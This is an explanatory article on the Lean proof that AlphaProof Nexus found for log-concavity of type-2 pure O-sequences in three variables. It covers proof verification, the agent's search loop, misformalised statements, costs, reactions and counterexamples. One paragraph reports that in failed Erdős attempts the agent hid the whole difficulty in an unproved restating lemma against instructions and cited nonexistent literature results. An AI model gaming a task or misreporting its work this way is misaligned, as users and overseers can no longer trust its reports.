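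3. It rejects any proof that uses an axiom beyond the standard three, which excludes `sorry`. It also rejects `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and leaves no proof for the kernel to check.

*SafeVerify* does not recheck the imported libraries or check that the target states the intended theorem. If the target defines type incorrectly, the proof will use the same definition and the comparison will still succeed.

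Readers who don't want to rely on the repository's definitions can write their own statement of the theorem, perhaps like the sample above, and derive it from the repository's theorem. This should mostly mean translating between the two sets of definitions. If Lean accepts the derivation, the published theorem implies the reader's version, and they need to trust only the definitions in their own file. Buzzard (2025) recommends *SafeVerify* for comparing a solution with a stated problem, and says it works "at a high level of paranoia". *Comparator* does a similar job and can also run a second kernel, nanoda, alongside Lean's own.

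The Lean version matters for any such check, because a proof that compiles in one version may fail in another for reasons unrelated to the mathematics. Tsoukalas and colleagues used version 4.27. They had to drop 8 of their 500 OEIS problems after an upgrade.

### When the formal statement is wrong

The project's Erdős problems came from a public collection of Lean statements. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the collection, calls a formal statement a misformalisation if it does not faithfully capture the intended one. The cause can be a translation error, missing detail in the original wording, or an original that does not say what its author meant. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalisations, at least 83% of which were translation errors. In one case, the formal statement of Erdős problem 124 had an unintended extra hypothesis. This made the theorem weaker than the question,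 but the AI-generated proof happened not to use the hypothesis.

Two of the Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus solved had a different fault in their wording, which used "density" without saying which kind. The natural density of a set of whole numbers is the limit of its share of the numbers from 1 to N as N grows. This limit need not exist. For example, the numbers with an odd number of digits make up about 91% of the numbers up to 999 but only 9% of those up to 9,999, and the share keeps swinging between these values. The upper density is the largest value that the share keeps coming close to, here 10/11, and the lower density is the smallest, here 1/11.

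Problem 741(i) starts from a set A for which the sums of two members have positive density, and asks whether A can always be divided into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density. The agent disproved the formal version, which used natural density. Thomas Bloom, who runs the online catalogue of Erdős problems, then observed that Erdős probably meant upper density, and the agent proved that version. Both proofs were valid, but the answer depended on which density the formal statement used.

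Problem 125 is about sums a + b, where a has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and b has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 4. Again, the agent first found a proof for natural density, and the catalogue's wording then changed to lower density. The agent showed that the lower density of these sums is zero. This does not settle whether their upper density is positive, which a reader of the original wording might also have wanted to know.

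The question about pure O-sequences is much less prone to this kind of problem, because it involves only finite counts and the definitions from 2010, 2022 and 2026 agree apart from the harmless extra cases. The remaining risk is a mistake in the Lean translation.

### A test by brute force

A program can test the theorem without Lean. There are (e + 1)(e + 2)/2 monomials of degree e in three variables, which is 66 for e = 10 and 231 for e = 20. That makes 2,145 pairs for e = 10, of which 165 use only two variables, and 26,565 pairs for e = 20. The following Python program lists the divisors of each pair, counts them by degree and tests every inner degree:

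```python
from itertools import combinations, product

def divisors(m):
    return set(product(*(range(a + 1) for a in m)))

def test(monomials, e):
    H = [0] * (e + 1)
    for u in set().union(*(divisors(m) for m in monomials)):
        H[sum(u)] += 1
    for d in range(1, e):
        if H[d] ** 2 < H[d - 1] * H[d + 1]:
            print("fails:", monomials, "degree", d, H)

for e in range(2, 21):
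    all_e = [(a, b, e - a - b)
             for a in range(e + 1) for b in range(e - a + 1)]
    for pair in combinations(all_e, 2):
        test(pair, e)
```

It goes through 127,509 pairs, which should take an ordinary laptop a few minutes at most. If the theorem is true, it prints nothing.

A broken program might also print nothing, so it helps to test a case that should fail. The call `test([(4,4,4), (10,1,1), (1,10,1), (1,1,10)], 12)` runs the program on Zanello's four monomials and should report a failure in degree 9. Replacing `<` with `<=` gives a stricter test, because the program then also prints every case of equality. According to the proof, the three entries should be equal in each of these cases, as in 1, 3, 3, 3, 2.

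The program counts divisors directly, so it doesn't depend on the division into two boxes or on any other step of the proof. It would catch a counterexample of low degree or a misunderstanding of the definitions, but it cannot prove the theorem for every e.

A search that finds no counterexample is weak evidence for log-concavity, as an example in four variables shows. Following Zanello's method, we can take y¹²z¹²w¹² and x²⁶y³z³w⁴, both of degree 36. In degrees 24, 25 and 26, the first monomial contributes 91, 78 and 66, and the second adds 80 each time. The sums are 171, 158 and 146. Log-concavity fails in degree 25 because 158² = 24,964 is 2 less than 171 × 146 = 24,966. A search that stopped at degree 35 would miss this pair, and degree 36 alone has almost 42 million pairs in four variables. There may be smaller counterexamples, but a search isn't guaranteed to find one early.

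### Checking the proof on paper

The prose proof takes about six pages and uses only school algebra, so a patient reader can verify the theorem without trusting Lean or DeepMind. Tsoukalas and colleagues call it a "deformalized" version of the Lean proof, which means it was written after the Lean proof. Lean's kernel never checked the prose version, so it needs to be checked separately.

Errors can occur at this stage. For example, the paper's link to the Lean proof for Erdős problem 741(ii) leads to the file for problem 12(ii), an error that no proof checker would catch.

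The prose version also states the formulas and bounds for a single box without proof, as elementary consequences of counting the box. A reader checking on paper has to supply the proofs, which the Lean version must include.

The Python program can help with this too. For each pair, it can compute the two boxes f and g and confirm that they add up to H and that neither has a second difference above 1. In inner degrees where Δ²H(d+1) is zero or negative, none of the five cases applies, and the surplus in the log-concavity inequality should be at least (ΔH(d))². Where Δ²H(d+1) is 1 or 2, the program can work out which case the degree belongs to and test the surplus against what the proof predicts:

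| Case | Predicted surplus in degree d |
|---|---|
| A1 and B1 | exactly H(d) |
| A2 and B2 | at least e − d + 1 |
| C | exactly 2(e − d + 1)(e − d + 2) |

If a reader has misread a formula or put a degree in the wrong case, these tests will probably fail at small e, and the failing pair will show which step to recheck.

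## How AlphaProof Nexus was used and what people did

The proof came out of a small trial in which Tsoukalas and colleagues gave their most capable agent eight problems in algebraic geometry. Some were textbook-style exercises and others were research questions about Hilbert functions. Four were open, and the agent solved two of them, including Zanello's question about two monomials in three variables.

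The paper describes this trial in one paragraph. It doesn't identify the other open problem that the agent solved or the two that it didn't, and it doesn't give the results for the four problems that were not open. The wording suggests that all the open problems concerned Hilbert functions. The team says that its repository contains all its Lean proofs, so the second theorem should be there. Of the eight problems, the paper includes a prose proof only for log-concavity.

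The agent solved two of the four open algebraic geometry problems, compared with 9 of 353 Erdős problems (about 2.5%) and 44 of 492 OEIS conjectures (about 9%). Four problems are too few for a meaningful success rate. The selection also differed, because the team tried every Erdős problem that had a Lean statement in the public collection, whereas people picked the eight algebraic geometry problems. The paper doesn't explain how they picked them.

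The team studied failures on the Erdős problems by reading the highest-rated partial proofs for a random sample of them. Often the agent had moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when the prompt told it not to. In several other cases it had left a lemma unproved and described it as a known result from the literature, but no such result existed. The two unsolved algebraic geometry problems may have failed in the same ways, but the paper doesn't discuss them.

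### How the agent searches for a proof

The input is a Lean file with the definitions, the theorem and the placeholder `sorry` where the proof should be. Special comments mark the parts that the agent may change, which can include an answer it has to find. In the file for Erdős problem 125, for example, the agent had to replace a default value with True or False and then prove that its choice was right. The paper doesn't say whether the agent also had to choose the answer to Zanello's question or only had to prove that the answer is yes.

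Tsoukalas and colleagues call a Lean file with such gaps a proof sketch. The agent keeps a shared pool of sketches, and several subagents work on them at the same time (ten in the team's cost comparisons). Each subagent repeats the following steps:

1. It takes one sketch from the pool to work on and two more for inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from the formal problem, the chosen sketch with its plan in ordinary language, and the results of earlier attempts to fill gaps. To vary the search, it sometimes adds an instruction such as to combine earlier ideas or to try something completely new.
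3. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large language model from Google, edits the sketch by search and replace. Lean compiles the file after each edit, and any error messages go back to the model. One session allows up to 90 edits.
4. During the session, Gemini can send unproved subgoals to AlphaProof up to five times. AlphaProof is an older DeepMind system that uses reinforcement learning to prove olympiad-level statements in Lean. It returns a proof, a disproof or a report that it found neither. Proofs go straight into the sketch, and the other responses go back to Gemini.
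5. After the session, a program checks that the theorem's statement is unchanged and collects the remaining gaps. It looks each one up in a store of subgoals that any subagent has already settled, and sends the new ones to AlphaProof.
6. If no gaps remain, *SafeVerify* makes the final check and the search ends. Otherwise the sketch goes back into the pool with its gaps.

The paper shows part of a run on problem 125. Gemini first wrote a sketch with four lemmas, and AlphaProof proved three of them in about ten minutes. The fourth contained the main difficulty, so Gemini split it into smaller lemmas. After several more edits, AlphaProof closed all the remaining gaps in under three minutes.

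Lean can check whether a proof is complete but cannot measure how close an incomplete sketch is to one, so separate subagents rank the sketches in the pool. They use Gemini 3.0 Flash, a cheaper model, and compare seven sketches at a time. Their instructions prioritize the overall strategy over the quality of the gaps. An acceptable gap can be a routine calculation but not the central idea of the proof.

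The rankings give each sketch an Elo rating, as in chess. A sketch rated 400 points above another is expected to rank higher in about 10 of 11 comparisons between the two.

The subagents do not simply take the highest-rated sketch each time. Among the 64 best, they choose the one with the highest score

q + 0.2 · √V / (v + 1),

where q is the rating rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, v is the number of times subagents have already chosen this sketch, and V is the total number of choices among the 64. Suppose that V is 100. A sketch that no subagent has tried yet gets a bonus of 2, while one with nine previous visits gets only 0.2. Even the lowest-rated newcomer, with a score of 2, then goes ahead of the highest-rated sketch if that one has had nine visits, because its score is 1.2. This keeps the search from pursuing a single approach for too long.

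### What subgoals this theorem offers

The following subgoals are only an illustration. They come from the finished proof and from mistakes that are easy to make, and are not a record of the run. A sketch for the theorem might contain these two lemmas:

```lean
import Mathlib

-- the number of divisors of m in degree d
def boxCount (m : Fin 3 → ℕ) (d : ℕ) : ℤ :=
  ((Finset.Icc 0 m).filter (fun u => u 0 + u 1 + u 2 = d)).card

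lemma surplus (h s w : ℤ) :
    (h + s) ^ 2 - h * (h + 2 * s + w) = s ^ 2 - h * w := by
  sorry

lemma second_difference (m : Fin 3 → ℕ) (t : ℕ) :
    boxCount m (t + 2) - 2 * boxCount m (t + 1) + boxCount m t ≤ 1 := by
  sorry
```

The first lemma is the identity that the whole proof depends on, written in the letters h, s and w used earlier. Lean's `ring` tactic, which multiplies out brackets, proves it in one step.

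The second lemma states that the second difference of a box is at most 1. Its proof needs several steps, so AlphaProof might fail to prove it in one go. Gemini could then split it into three lemmas: one for the number of divisors in two variables, one for the formula for the second difference, and one for the cases according to how many exponents are at least t.

The sum of two log-concave lists is not always log-concave, but a lemma claiming that it is would be a natural first attempt, since the order ideal splits into two boxes that each have a log-concave list. AlphaProof might disprove this lemma with a small counterexample. A disproof is more useful than a failed proof attempt because it rules out the plan, so Gemini can look for another one, such as working with second differences.

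A third kind of subgoal is true but useless. A sketch could prove the identity and then leave a single gap, the inequality

H(d−1) · Δ²H(d+1) ≤ (ΔH(d))²

for every inner degree d. It would look almost finished, but by the identity this inequality is equivalent to the theorem, so the sketch would have proved only a line of algebra. The same thing happened in many of the failed Erdős attempts. A sketch that leaves the five cases as separate gaps is much closer to a proof, because each case has a definite formula or bound to work with.

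The search stops at the first complete proof, and no later stage shortens it. This may explain why the published argument has unnecessary steps, such as the term in case B1 that is always zero. The people who wrote the prose version could also have introduced them.

### What people did

The paper lists who did what for the project as a whole. Together with the design of the agent, this gives the following division of labour:

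| Task | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing problems and validating the solutions | Tsoukalas, Firsching, Bérczi, Suggala and Wagner |
| Writing problems in Lean | Firsching, Tsoukalas, Surina, Ruiz, Michalewski, Chaudhuri and Wieser |
| Finding the Lean proofs | AlphaProof Nexus |
| Checking the Lean proofs | Lean and *SafeVerify* |
| Drafting prose proofs | the agent, with Michalewski supplying the drafts |
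| Writing the final prose proofs | Bérczi, Wagner, Firsching, Tsoukalas, Surina and Grosu |

Gergely Bérczi, an associate professor of mathematics at Aarhus University, is the only author from outside Google. Tsoukalas and colleagues describe him as the first research mathematician to use the system. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* gives the same account of his role, which was to identify suitable problems, validate solutions and help write the prose proofs. He also tested another Google DeepMind system, AI Co-Mathematician, on questions that included log-concavity conjectures. He may therefore have suggested Zanello's question, but neither source identifies who chose it, wrote it in Lean or wrote up its proof.

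Choosing and formalising a problem can take more judgement than it seems. Problem 57 on the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems, another of the team's targets, asks whether two spaces of functions are the same. The agent solved the problem for real-valued functions, but Green then told the team that he had meant complex-valued ones. The agent couldn't settle that version directly. Numerical calculations suggested a counterexample, the team wrote it as a precise statement in Lean, and the agent proved that it works.

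For the Hilbert function problem, it is less clear how much people contributed to the idea of the proof. Users can give the agent background in ordinary language or in Lean, and the prompt has a place for reading material. The memoir by Boij and colleagues contains the split into two boxes, and Iarrobino's paper contains similar algebra with differences. If the team supplied either text, the agent had a large part of the plan from the start. Gemini may also have learned this material in training. The AlphaProof Nexus paper doesn't report what background the agent received or which earlier results it used, so we can't tell whether the agent rediscovered the split or took it from the literature. Either way, AlphaProof Nexus produced the complete Lean proof, including the case analysis that the earlier papers lacked.

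### Cost, running time and number of attempts

Tsoukalas and colleagues don't report what the proof of this theorem cost, how long the agent ran or how many attempts it needed. They give a cost of "a few hundred dollars" per problem only for the nine solved Erdős problems. Press coverage repeated that figure, for instance in the headline of The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*. Aarhus University gives it as the typical cost for the Erdős problems and the OEIS conjectures together.

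Even there, the figure covers only runs on the nine problems that the agent could solve. It leaves out the search through all 353 problems to find them, which the team calls a significant investment in computing. AlphaProof added about $60 per problem. Costs varied widely between runs on the same problem, so a single figure for the Hilbert function theorem would be a poor guide to the cost of repeating the run.

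The team's comparison of agents has the same limit. They retried the nine Erdős problems with a basic agent, in which copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro edit a file using Lean's feedback, without AlphaProof or a shared pool. It solved all nine. The full agent was two to five times cheaper on two of the problems but cost about twice as much on most of the others. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the basic agent with smaller Gemini models solved any of them.

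These results suggest that most of the system's success came from a strong language model with access to Lean. It is reasonable to expect the same for the Hilbert function theorem, since its proof breaks down into many short calculations. But this is only a guess, because the team reports no run of the basic agent on that theorem.

### Publication in *Science* and reactions

The preprint came out in May 2026, and *Science* published the peer-reviewed paper on 8 October. 张 (2026) describes the published version in *深度思维”AI系统探索科研级数学问题*, giving the same main results as the preprint and mentioning algebraic geometry only in a list of fields. According to 张, a commentary in the same issue of *Science* declared that the era of AI for research-level mathematics had arrived.

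Other reactions were more reserved. The Science Media Center Germany, which collects expert comments for journalists, published several as *KI in der Mathematik* (Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus, 2026). Johannes Schmitt, a mathematician at ETH Zürich, said that some of the solutions were real progress on small questions that people had tried and failed to answer, while others were only partial or closely resembled existing work that nobody had recognised as a route to a proof. He praised the team for publishing both Lean and prose proofs, but pointed out that outsiders cannot use the system.

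Schmitt was commenting on the results as a group and said he was not an expert in their fields. He is also connected to the project through Bérczi, who helped build an AI system for mathematics in another project that Schmitt leads. His description of small questions that people had tried to answer fits the log-concavity theorem well, because Zanello had settled most of the neighbouring cases but not this one.

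By October, Schmitt considered the AlphaProof Nexus results clearly less important than the proofs that OpenAI and Anthropic had published since May. The paper by Schmitt and colleagues appeared just after an AI solved a special case of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Problems, and OpenAI released further proofs.

The specialists' published assessments of the question predate the proof. Zanello's paper, which singled out this case, appeared in the *Journal of Commutative Algebra* in 2024, two years earlier.

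In SMC España's *Diseñan AlphaProof Nexus, una nueva herramienta de IA para abordar demostraciones matemáticas* (2026), the language-technology researcher Pablo Haya cites a warning by the mathematician Terence Tao that when an AI goes straight to a proof, people lose some of what they would have learned by trying to solve the problem. Tao considers this knowledge as valuable as the proof itself.

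For this theorem the loss is probably small, because the proof is short enough for readers to analyze. For instance, they can see that case B1 is case A1 again, which the published proof doesn't mention.

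## Where the argument stops working

The proof depends on two facts about monomials in three variables. The divisors of two monomials of equal degree form a box plus one shifted box, and the second difference of a box is never more than 1. Both facts can fail in four variables. The decomposition into boxes can also fail for three monomials in three variables, and it has no counterpart for general polynomials.

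### Four variables

The split requires m₂ to have a larger exponent than m₁ in exactly one variable. The monomials x²y² and z²w² each have a larger exponent than the other in two variables, so swapping them doesn't help. The divisors of z²w² that don't divide x²y² are all of its divisors except 1, and their counts by degree, starting from degree 0, are 0, 2, 3, 2, 1. These leftover divisors don't form a shifted box, because a shifted box has a single lowest member, which makes its first nonzero count 1, and here there are two, z and w.

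We can cut the leftover into two boxes, z times the divisors of zw² and w times the divisors of w. But the five cases rely on all boxes ending in the same degree, and the smaller box ends in degree 2 while the whole list ends in degree 4. The list, 1, 4, 6, 4, 2, is still log-concave.

The bound on second differences fails because the formula for a box in four variables has (1 − q)⁴ in the denominator, and taking differences twice cancels only two of the four factors. The box of x³y³z³w³ starts 1, 4, 10, 20. Its first differences are 1, 3, 6, 10, and its second differences are 1, 2, 3, 4. The second differences grow further for larger exponents, so checking the values 1 and 2 is no longer enough.

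Log-concavity can also fail outright. Zanello gives a family of pairs in four variables, one for each degree from 42 up. In degree 42, the pair is x¹⁴y¹⁴z¹⁴ and x³⁰y⁴z⁴w⁴. Their common divisors all divide x¹⁴y⁴z⁴, which has degree 22, so above that degree we can simply add the two boxes:

| Degree | 28 | 29 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box of x¹⁴y¹⁴z¹⁴ | 120 | 105 | 91 |
| Box of x³⁰y⁴z⁴w⁴ | 125 | 125 | 125 |
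| Sum | 245 | 230 | 216 |

The second row is constant because y, z and w can each have any exponent from 0 to 4, and the exponent of x makes up the rest of the degree. Log-concavity fails in degree 29 because 230² = 52,900 is less than 245 × 216 = 52,920.

The second difference here is only 1, since the list falls by 15 and then by 14. The failure comes from the size of the second box. In three variables, a box that ends in degree 42 has at most 105 members in degree 29, because there are 105 monomials of degree 13. In four variables there are 560 such monomials, so a box can have 125 members in that degree.

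The pair y¹²z¹²w¹² and x²⁶y³z³w⁴, the four-variable example from the discussion of brute-force tests, shows that the split alone does not guarantee log-concavity. The second monomial has the larger exponent only in x, so the divisors do form a box plus one shifted box. In degree 25 the example matches case A2, since the box of y¹²z¹²w¹² has second difference 1 in the next degree and the shifted box is constant. Only the upper bound on the shifted box fails. It would be 78 in three variables, but the actual count is 80.

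More variables make the failure larger. Zanello's five-variable version multiplies the second monomial by a new variable, which doubles its constant contribution from 125 to 250, while the threshold for failure rises only from 105 to 120. The three entries become 386, 370 and 355, and the inequality fails by 130.

### Three or more monomials in three variables

When a third monomial is added, its new divisors may not form a shifted box. This happens with x²y, y²z and xz². The divisors of x²y and y²z split as usual and give 1, 3, 4, 2. Adding xz² contributes three new divisors, xz, z² and xz², which do not form a shifted box because xz and z² are both lowest members. Their counts are 0, 0, 2, 1, with a second difference of 2 in degree 2. Changing the order does not help, because replacing x by y, y by z and z by x permutes the three monomials. The full list, 1, 3, 6, 3, is still log-concave.

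Log-concavity can fail even when every leftover is a box. In three variables, the smallest type with a published counterexample is 4. Zanello's example uses the monomials x⁴y⁴z⁴, x¹⁰yz, xy¹⁰z and xyz¹⁰, and its list contains 27, 22, 18. The new divisors of x¹⁰yz are x⁵ times the divisors of x⁵yz, and the other two long monomials work the same way. This gives four boxes, all ending in degree 12 and all with second differences of at most 1. The three added boxes together exceed the limit of 10 in degree 9, which a single added box could not do.

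Zanello expected similar constructions to work for other small types but considered the question for all large types nontrivial. A variation on the same example in fact covers every type from 4 up. For type 5, we add x¹⁰y². Its new divisors in degrees 8, 9 and 10 are x⁶y², x⁷y² and x⁸y², so the entries become 28, 23 and 19, and 23² = 529 is less than 28 × 19 = 532. The `test` function in the Python program above can confirm this:

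```python
test([(4,4,4), (10,1,1), (1,10,1), (1,1,10), (10,2,0)], 12)
```

The monomials x¹⁰z², x²y¹⁰, y¹⁰z², x²z¹⁰ and y²z¹⁰ each also add 1 to all three entries and make the inequality fail by 1 more, which covers types 4 to 10.

For larger types, let k ≥ 2 be even and let e = 3k + 6. The first monomial is (xyz)^(k+2). Each of the others is one variable to the power 2k + 6 times a monomial of degree k in the other two. The example above is the case k = 2.

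1. In degrees 2k + 4, 2k + 5 and 2k + 6, the first monomial contributes consecutive triangular numbers, and the middle one is (k + 2)(k + 3)/2.
2. In these degrees the other monomials contribute a constant. Their divisors contain one variable to at least the power k + 4, so they do not divide the first monomial, and those with different long variables do not overlap.
3. The three monomials whose two short exponents are both k/2 contribute 3(k + 2)²/4. This is more than (k + 2)(k + 3)/2, so log-concavity fails by Zanello's fact about triangular numbers.
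4. Adding more monomials of this form only increases the constant. There are 3(k + 1) of them, so log-concavity fails for every type from 4 to 3k + 4.

Since k can be as large as we like, no type from 4 up guarantees log-concavity in three variables. The same method gives counterexamples in four or more variables for every type from 2 up. A single long monomial is enough to start with in that case, because its constant contribution is a product of at least three factors and eventually outgrows any triangular number.

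Type 3 in three variables is the only undecided case for pure O-sequences. Two long monomials contribute at most (k + 2)²/2, which is always below the threshold, so this construction cannot produce a counterexample. The 2026 proof does not extend directly to this case. Even if the divisors form three boxes, the estimate from case B2 gives only H(D) ≤ 3(σ + 1)(σ + 2)/2, where σ is the distance from the end of the list. The guaranteed value of (ΔH(D))² is (σ + 2)², which is large enough only when σ is 0 or 1.

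Zanello also asked for the smallest t such that, in three variables, every type from t upward has a pure O-sequence that is not log-concave. The answer is now known to be 3 or 4, depending on whether type 3 has such a sequence.

### Polynomials instead of monomials

For level algebras that come from arbitrary polynomials, counting monomials does not give the dimension of the space that the partial derivatives span. For example, (x + y + z)² contains all six monomials of degree 2, but its first derivatives all equal 2(x + y + z), so its list is 1, 1, 1.

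For a single polynomial in three variables, the bound on second differences survives, by the same facts about first differences and symmetry that Iarrobino used. What is missing is the split. Over the rational numbers, take

F = x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ and G = (x + y)⁴ + (x + z)⁴ + (y + z)⁴.

In degree 2, the derivatives of F span the same space as x², y² and z², and those of G span the same space as (x + y)², (x + z)² and (y + z)². Together they span all six dimensions. The lists are:

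| Degree | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F alone | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| G alone | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| F and G together | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Whichever polynomial comes first, the other adds the counts 0, 0, 3, 3, 1. The first nonzero count of a shifted box is 1, so these counts do not come from one.

The combined list is log-concave, but the theorem does not cover it, because no two monomials produce it. A monomial of degree 4 in three variables has at most three divisors of degree 3, and it has three only if all the variables occur. To reach 6 in degree 3, both monomials would need three such divisors, with none in common. But then both would be divisible by xyz, which has degree 3, so they would share a divisor after all.

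Whether all level Hilbert functions of codimension 3 and type 2 are log-concave is still open, and Zanello makes no prediction. Zanello does list five related questions about these functions:

- **Are they all unimodal?** A proof of log-concavity would imply this. Zanello ranks it among the most important open cases of unimodality for level algebras.
- **Are they flawless?** This means that h(i) ≤ h(e − i) for every i up to e/2. Zanello believes so, but several attempts at a proof failed.
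- **Are they differentiable in the first half?** This means that the first differences there are themselves the start of a Hilbert function. Zanello considers a positive answer reasonable to expect.
- **Do they satisfy the Interval Conjecture?** Zanello proposed this conjecture in 2009 for all level functions. It states that if two level lists differ in only one degree, then every value between the two also gives a level list. For instance, xyz and xz² give 1, 3, 4, 2, while xyz and x³ + y³ + z³ give 1, 3, 6, 2. The list in between, 1, 3, 5, 2, comes from xyz and x³ + y³.
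- **Are they the same over every field?** Migliore and Zanello conjectured that no list is level in one characteristic but not in another.

A negative answer to the question about differentiability would mean that some algebra from a single polynomial in three variables lacks the weak Lefschetz property. Javadekar (2026), in *On the weak Lefschetz property of Artinian Gorenstein algebras of codimension three*, reports that nobody has settled whether such an algebra exists in characteristic zero, although the conjecture is that none does.

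Javadekar proves the property over any infinite field when the list reaches its maximum in at least three degrees, a case that Miró-Roig had settled over algebraically closed fields of characteristic zero. Javadekar multiplies by a general linear form and measures how much of each degree lies outside the image. This amount is constant between the peak degrees. If it were not zero, all the polynomials of some degree in the ideal would share a factor, which an earlier theorem of Migliore and Zanello rules out.

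Even a complete solution to the Lefschetz problem would not settle log-concavity, because the descent would remain.

Javadekar's paper from August 2026 is the closest later work, but it does not deal with log-concavity. As of early December 2026, no paper seems to extend the DeepMind theorem, shorten its proof or prove it another way. Nor does any paper seem to settle whether log-concavity holds for three monomials or for two general polynomials in three variables.

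### Unimodality by counting alone

The theorem gives a new proof of unimodality for two monomials in three variables, since a positive log-concave list is always unimodal. Unlike the proof by Boij and colleagues, this one does not use the weak Lefschetz property.

Unimodality does not even require the full strength of log-concavity. The five cases already determine the sign of the first difference wherever Δ²H(d+1) is positive:

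- In cases A1 and B1, ΔH(d) = d + 1, so the list is still rising.
- In case A2, ΔH(d) is at most −3. The next difference is larger by 1, so it is at most −2.
- In case B2, ΔH(d+1) is at most −2.
- In case C, ΔH(d) is at most −6. The next difference is larger by 2, so it is at most −4.

In all other degrees, ΔH(d+1) is no larger than ΔH(d). So once the list stops rising, it never rises again, and once it starts to fall, it falls at every step up to degree e. Boij and colleagues' theorem still gives more information about the algebra, because it describes the multiplication maps, which the counts do not determine.
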